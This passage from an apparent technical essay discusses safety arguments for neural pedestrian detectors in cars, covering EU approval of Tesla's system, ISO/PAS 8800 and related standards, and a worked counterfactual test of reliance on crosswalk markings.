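The Netherlands then campaigned for approval across the EU. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which Avenoso directs, objected to the procedure. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warns that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could rely on one country's decision to allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads.

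Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*, reports that the Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. This objection concerns how the car drives, not what it perceives. Anyone can understand it without access to the network, because people can observe a car's speed and look up the limit. An outsider who suspected that the system missed people in dark clothes would find this much harder to check, since a few test drives could not establish how often it happens.

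People often confuse transparency to the regulator with transparency to the public. In this case, RDW may have seen detailed test results, internal documents and recordings, which would make the system fairly transparent to the regulator but still closed to the public. Neither kind of transparency would necessarily make the network interpretable.

RDW could also publish the number of pedestrian encounters it staged, the speeds, the lighting, the number of times the driver had to intervene and the criteria for passing, without revealing how Tesla built or trained its software. Outsiders could then at least check how much the tests prove. Tesla might object that competitors would learn about its software's weaknesses. That is a real commercial concern, but people who share the road with the car also have an interest in knowing about those weaknesses.

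## How a generated explanation could support a safety argument

Under the EU's approval rules, a manufacturer must submit a logical safety argument, but it can largely decide how to build one for a neural network. Engineers usually turn to technical standards for the details. These standards give more guidance on how to argue and test than on how to explain a network's outputs.

### What the standards ask about explainability

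The main standard for AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A PAS is a specification that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, AI is developing too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on principles for arguing that a particular system is safe.

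One of its annexes discusses the safety-related properties of AI systems, and *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that explainability is among them. ISO labels this annex "informative", which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements. In ISO's draft of August 2024, another informative annex names heat maps and "interpretable latent features" as measures developers can take. ISO lists the 2024 edition as due for revision, and in October 2026 it registered a project for general requirements, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), as part of a full series of standards.

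ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as missed detections. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger these failures, such as dusk or a missing crosswalk, and a generated explanation can suggest which conditions to investigate. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO had a working draft of its successor by July 2026.

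The American standard UL 4600, now in its third edition (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023), covers vehicles that drive without supervision and is organised around a safety case. The standard's committee planned to discuss proposals in April 2026 that included an example safety case, according to a meeting notice from the US consumer safety agency (CPSC, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The standard's scope, which GlobalSpec reproduces, includes the effects of biased training data and inaccurate simulation models, both of which matter to anyone who offers generated images as evidence.

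AMLAS is a method, not a standard, for building a safety case for a neural network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) developed it at the University of York and describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages cover the network's role in the car, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of the safety case. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), focuses mainly on traditional networks, not generative AI. AMLAS therefore suits a detector better than a generative tool that explains the detector.

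The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes further, and its 2024 guidance on machine learning includes objectives specifically for explainability. Applicants should identify who needs explanations, such as developers, investigators or pilots, and what each group needs to know. They should also document the methods that will provide this information. Explanations for pilots should be clear and arrive in time to be useful. The difference from cars is partly because the guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. A pilot has to decide whether to follow a system's advice, while nobody in a driverless car has to do so.

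### An argument about crosswalk markings

Suppose a set of counterfactual images suggests that a detector relies partly on crosswalk markings to find pedestrians. Its developer wants to claim in the safety case that the detector does not depend on these markings. All figures in this example are invented.

Paterson and colleagues use a notation that divides a safety argument into claims, context, assumptions and evidence. In that form, the argument might look like this:

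| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without crosswalk markings, the detector finds at most 1 percentage point fewer pedestrians |
| Context | Town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and at dusk |
| Strategy | Remove the markings, keep everything else the same and compare the results |
| Assumptions | The edits change only the markings, the labels are correct, and the frames represent these streets |
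| Evidence | 1,000 real camera frames, each with and without markings |

The developer should choose the limit of 1 point before running the test. "Does not depend" is otherwise too vague to fail.

Each of the 1,000 frames shows one labelled pedestrian on a crosswalk. An image generator repaints the stripes as plain asphalt, and engineers run the detector on both versions. The detector misses 20 pedestrians before the edit and 90 after it.

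To check whether chance could explain the difference, engineers count the pedestrians whose result changed. Let $b$ be the number whom the detector found only before the edit, and $c$ the number whom it found only afterwards. If the edit made no difference, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and the following figure would rarely exceed 2:

$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

With $b = 75$ and $c = 5$, the test statistic is $70/\sqrt{80} = 7.8$. The estimated drop is 7 points, with a 95% interval from about 5.3 to 8.7. Even the low end is far above the limit, so the evidence counts against the claim.

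The result could have supported the safety argument if, for example, $b$ and $c$ had both been 5. The estimated drop would then have been zero, give or take 0.6 points, which is within the limit.

### What to rule out first

The seven-point drop shows that the edited frames are harder for the detector. The engineers have to rule out other explanations before they attribute the drop to the missing stripes.

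The generator may have left artefacts. The stripes run under the pedestrian's feet, so repainting them can blur her shoes or remove her shadow. Even passing a frame through the generator without any edit can change fine textures throughout the picture. Control edits can measure these effects. Here are two possible sets of results, both of which include the drop from 980 to 910:

| Version of the 1,000 frames | Found, if the markings matter | Found, if the editing does the damage |
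|---|---|---|
| Original | 980 | 980 |
| Passed through the generator without an edit | 977 | 930 |
| Equal area of plain road repainted near the feet | 970 | 914 |
| Markings removed | 910 | 910 |
| Markings removed, then painted back | 968 | 912 |

In the middle column, the detector misses 60 more pedestrians when the markings are removed than when plain road is repainted, and it finds most of them again once the stripes return. The markings are therefore the likely cause. In the right-hand column, the difference is only four pedestrians, so most of the drop comes from the generator. That result would not establish the original claim either. The engineers would need a better generator, because a test on damaged pictures is weak evidence about how the detector handles clean ones.

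Some labels may also be wrong. If the generator painted over a half-hidden pedestrian along with the stripes, the detector was right not to report her. Suppose reviewers find that 15 of the 75 newly missed pedestrians are no longer recognisable. Without those frames, the detector found 965 of 985 pedestrians (98.0%) before the edit and 910 (92.4%) after it. The drop shrinks to 5.6 points but remains well above the limit. The reviewers should also check frames in which the detector still found the pedestrian, without being told the detector's result for any frame. Otherwise they will remove only errors that count against the detector. They should also look for faint traces of stripes, since an incomplete edit could hide a real dependence on them.

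The frames may not represent the streets in the claim. If the 1,000 frames come from 50 recordings, most of the 75 losses could come from three or four recordings of the same junction, and the calculation above would overstate the evidence because it treats the frames as independent. Engineers should compare whole recordings as well as frames. Every frame also shows someone on a crosswalk. People who cross elsewhere may step out from between parked cars or walk diagonally, and erasing the stripes under a person on a crosswalk doesn't reproduce those situations.

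### Real roads without markings

Since failures in generated images may not occur in real ones, engineers should repeat the comparison with real images. Road crews sometimes resurface a street and repaint the crosswalk days later. A test car that drives there before and after the repainting can record people crossing with and without the markings. Fresh asphalt is darker than old asphalt, though, and the weather and the pedestrians will differ between drives. On a test track, engineers can control more of these differences by laying down removable stripes and having the same people cross with and without them.

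About 300 independent crossings of each kind would usually reveal a real drop of seven points. Confirming that the drop is at most one point takes far more. If the detector finds 98% of pedestrians in both conditions, engineers need about 1,500 crossings of each kind before the 95% interval fits within the limit. Edited frames require fewer pedestrians because each one appears in both conditions. It therefore makes sense to use the generator for the large comparison and to check the result on real roads.

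If the drop is real, the developer can retrain the detector on more images of pedestrians on unmarked roads and repeat the test on new frames, because reusing the original 1,000 would show only that the detector had improved on those streets.

### Assurance for the explaining tool

In the crosswalk argument, the image generator is a measuring instrument, so the safety case needs evidence that it measures correctly. Engineers already face this problem with ordinary software. A faulty compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can introduce an error into a car, and a faulty test program can miss one. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics and software, therefore requires developers to assess what harm a malfunctioning tool could do and how likely someone is to notice. The greater the harm and the smaller the chance of noticing, the more evidence developers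 need that the tool works. UL 4600 also includes tool qualification among its required topics (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020).

For the crosswalk test, qualification of the generator should concentrate on cases where it leaves enough of the stripes for the detector to use, because the count then stays high and the safety case contains a false claim. If the generator instead spoils good pictures, engineers waste time investigating a sound detector.

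Engineers could train 20 detectors to rely on crosswalk markings, for example by giving them almost no pictures of people on unmarked roads. They would confirm the flaw on a track, then test whether the edited frames reveal it. Even if the test revealed the flaw in all 20 detectors, the 95% upper bound on its chance of missing such a flaw would be 14%. Engineers should also run the test on detectors that do not rely on markings, to measure false alarms. If the generator were updated, they would have to repeat at least part of this work.

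Spot-checking the pictures is faster than checking them all but may miss too many faults. If reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen edits and find no faults, up to about 3% of all the edits could still be faulty. That could affect 30 of the 1,000 frames, three times the 1-point limit in the claim. At ten seconds per frame, one person could check all 1,000 in under three hours.

Standards for such tools are still incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the software used to develop AI, but ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, cites a draft of ISO 22440 that has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until such rules are final, manufacturers and assessors have to agree between themselves on how to assess these tools.

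The example argument in the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes "assurance claim points", where developers attach a separate argument for trusting a piece of evidence or an assumption. The results from the 20 flawed detectors would belong at the claim point for the edited frames.

### When the tool and the detector share blind spots

Testing a tool on its own can't show whether it makes the same mistakes as the detector. The risk of shared mistakes is greater when both learned from the same images or started from the same pretrained network.

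Suppose a developer uses a vision-language model to find and label pedestrians for a test. The recordings contain 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in dark clothes at dusk. The detector misses 50 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900, so its true miss rate is 6%. The labelling model learned from the same daytime pictures as the detector and misses 45 of the 50 people the detector missed at dusk. Those 45 never enter the test, which now contains 955 pedestrians and 15 misses. The measured miss rate is 1.6%, about a quarter of the true rate.

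If the labelling model had overlooked 45 pedestrians at random, the detector would have missed only about three of them. The test would have shown 57 misses among 955 pedestrians, which is still 6%. The number of labelling errors is the same in both cases, so the distortion in the measured miss rate comes from their overlap with the detector's errors.

An image generator can cause the same problem. It may draw unusual pedestrians so badly that reviewers discard the pictures, or it may replace them with more typical ones, whom the detector finds easily. Either way, the test leaves out some of the pedestrians it was most needed for.

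A tool from another company may still not be independent of the detector, because many developers train on the same public images and few publish a full list of their data. Engineers can measure how often both models miss the same pedestrians by having people label a random sample of frames without help from either model, preferably with lidar data to reveal people whom the camera barely shows. If the tool misses pedestrians much more often when the detector misses them too, its labels and explanations cannot serve as independent evidence for those cases.

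### The argument that explanations are necessary

Kuznietsov and colleagues held that cars could not rely fully on black boxes. Priyadershi and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, argue more specifically from the standards. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a road condition triggers a weakness in an AI component, the weakness causes an error, and the error spreads through the car. Developers have to analyse the errors and weaknesses in this chain, so Priyadershi and colleagues argue that the evidence must contain causes and effects. A ranked list of important features does not contain causes or effects, even if the ranking is accurate.

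They used ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and AMLAS to derive 19 criteria for seven stages of a system's life, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. They then judged whether six kinds of explanation could meet each criterion. One kind was the structural causal model, a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with equations for calculating the effect of changing a cause.

| Kind of explanation | Criteria met | Partly met | Not met |
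|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from a driving VLA | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

They conclude that only causal methods provide the right type of evidence for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. At the other four stages, other methods do equally well or better. Counterfactual explanations and written reasons, the two kinds generative models usually supply, are therefore useful but not sufficient for the safety argument at the three stages where they consider causal evidence necessary.

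This conclusion depends heavily on how the paper interprets the standards. It takes "causal" in the strict sense of predicting the effect of an intervention, and acknowledges that other readings would favour particular methods less. The paper also assigns the scores itself, based only on the form of each explanation, so a causal model with all its arrows in the wrong places would receive the same score as a correct one.

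Their own experiment tested the path produced by a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model, not a separate perception network. They altered 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, including fog, rain and changes in brightness. At the strictest statistical threshold they used, the causal model linked only three of the seven alterations to changes in the car's path. A plain comparison of altered and unaltered clips found an effect for all seven.

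The crosswalk test makes the same kind of comparison. Engineers change the markings and measure what happens, so they can answer a strictly causal question without a causal model of the whole system. The test does not show whether the encoder or the head relies on the stripes, or what the planner would do after a miss.

### The argument that measured performance is enough

The opposing view is that a safety case needs to establish how often the detector fails within its operational design domain, and that the reasons for those failures matter only to the people who repair it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) comes close to this position. It proposes statistical methods for showing that a system is safe enough, and finds that they largely apply whatever technology the system uses. Neural networks need extra care, partly because they can perform worse on new data than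 on familiar data.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for Britain's standards body, BSI, Hawkins (2025) builds an example safety argument for a stop-sign detector. He starts from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement that the detector find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. He then requires the detector to reach a minimum score in different levels of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and on damaged or partly hidden signs. People who did not develop the detector create the final test data. Generative AI adds glare and rain to real pictures, and people check random samples of the results.

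Hawkins's example shows how much of a safety argument measurements can support, though he does not argue that explanations are unnecessary. Each figure can be traced to a hazard on the road. An explanation has no such link by itself, because a detector can miss too many pedestrians even when engineers fully understand why.

Measurements can hide a weakness, however, if nobody thinks to test for it. Suppose that 95% of pedestrians in the operational design domain cross on markings, where the detector from the crosswalk example finds 98%, and 5% cross elsewhere, where it finds 91%. Overall it finds

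$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 91\% = 97.65\%$$

This easily meets a 95% requirement like the one Hawkins sets for stop signs. The detector would fail that requirement if the developer also tested unmarked roads separately, but a list of rain, fog, glare and darkness would not prompt anyone to do so.

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Reliance on crosswalk markings is one such unintended property. A counterfactual image, a heat map or a language model's guess can alert engineers to it, and so can an experienced tester who knows about the Tempe crash. The evidence for the safety case, however, is the measured drop from 980 to 910, together with the controls. That evidence would be just as strong if a wrong explanation had prompted the test. Explanations are therefore valuable for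 finding tests, but the case for requiring them as evidence when approving a detector is weak.

The case for generated explanations is stronger after a crash, when investigators need to know why the car failed to detect a particular person and which part to repair, which a miss rate does not show. But the methods are not yet reliable enough for this either. Priyadershi and colleagues trained a model to identify which alteration had disturbed a driving system from the system's later signals. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% it would have scored by always naming the most common alteration.
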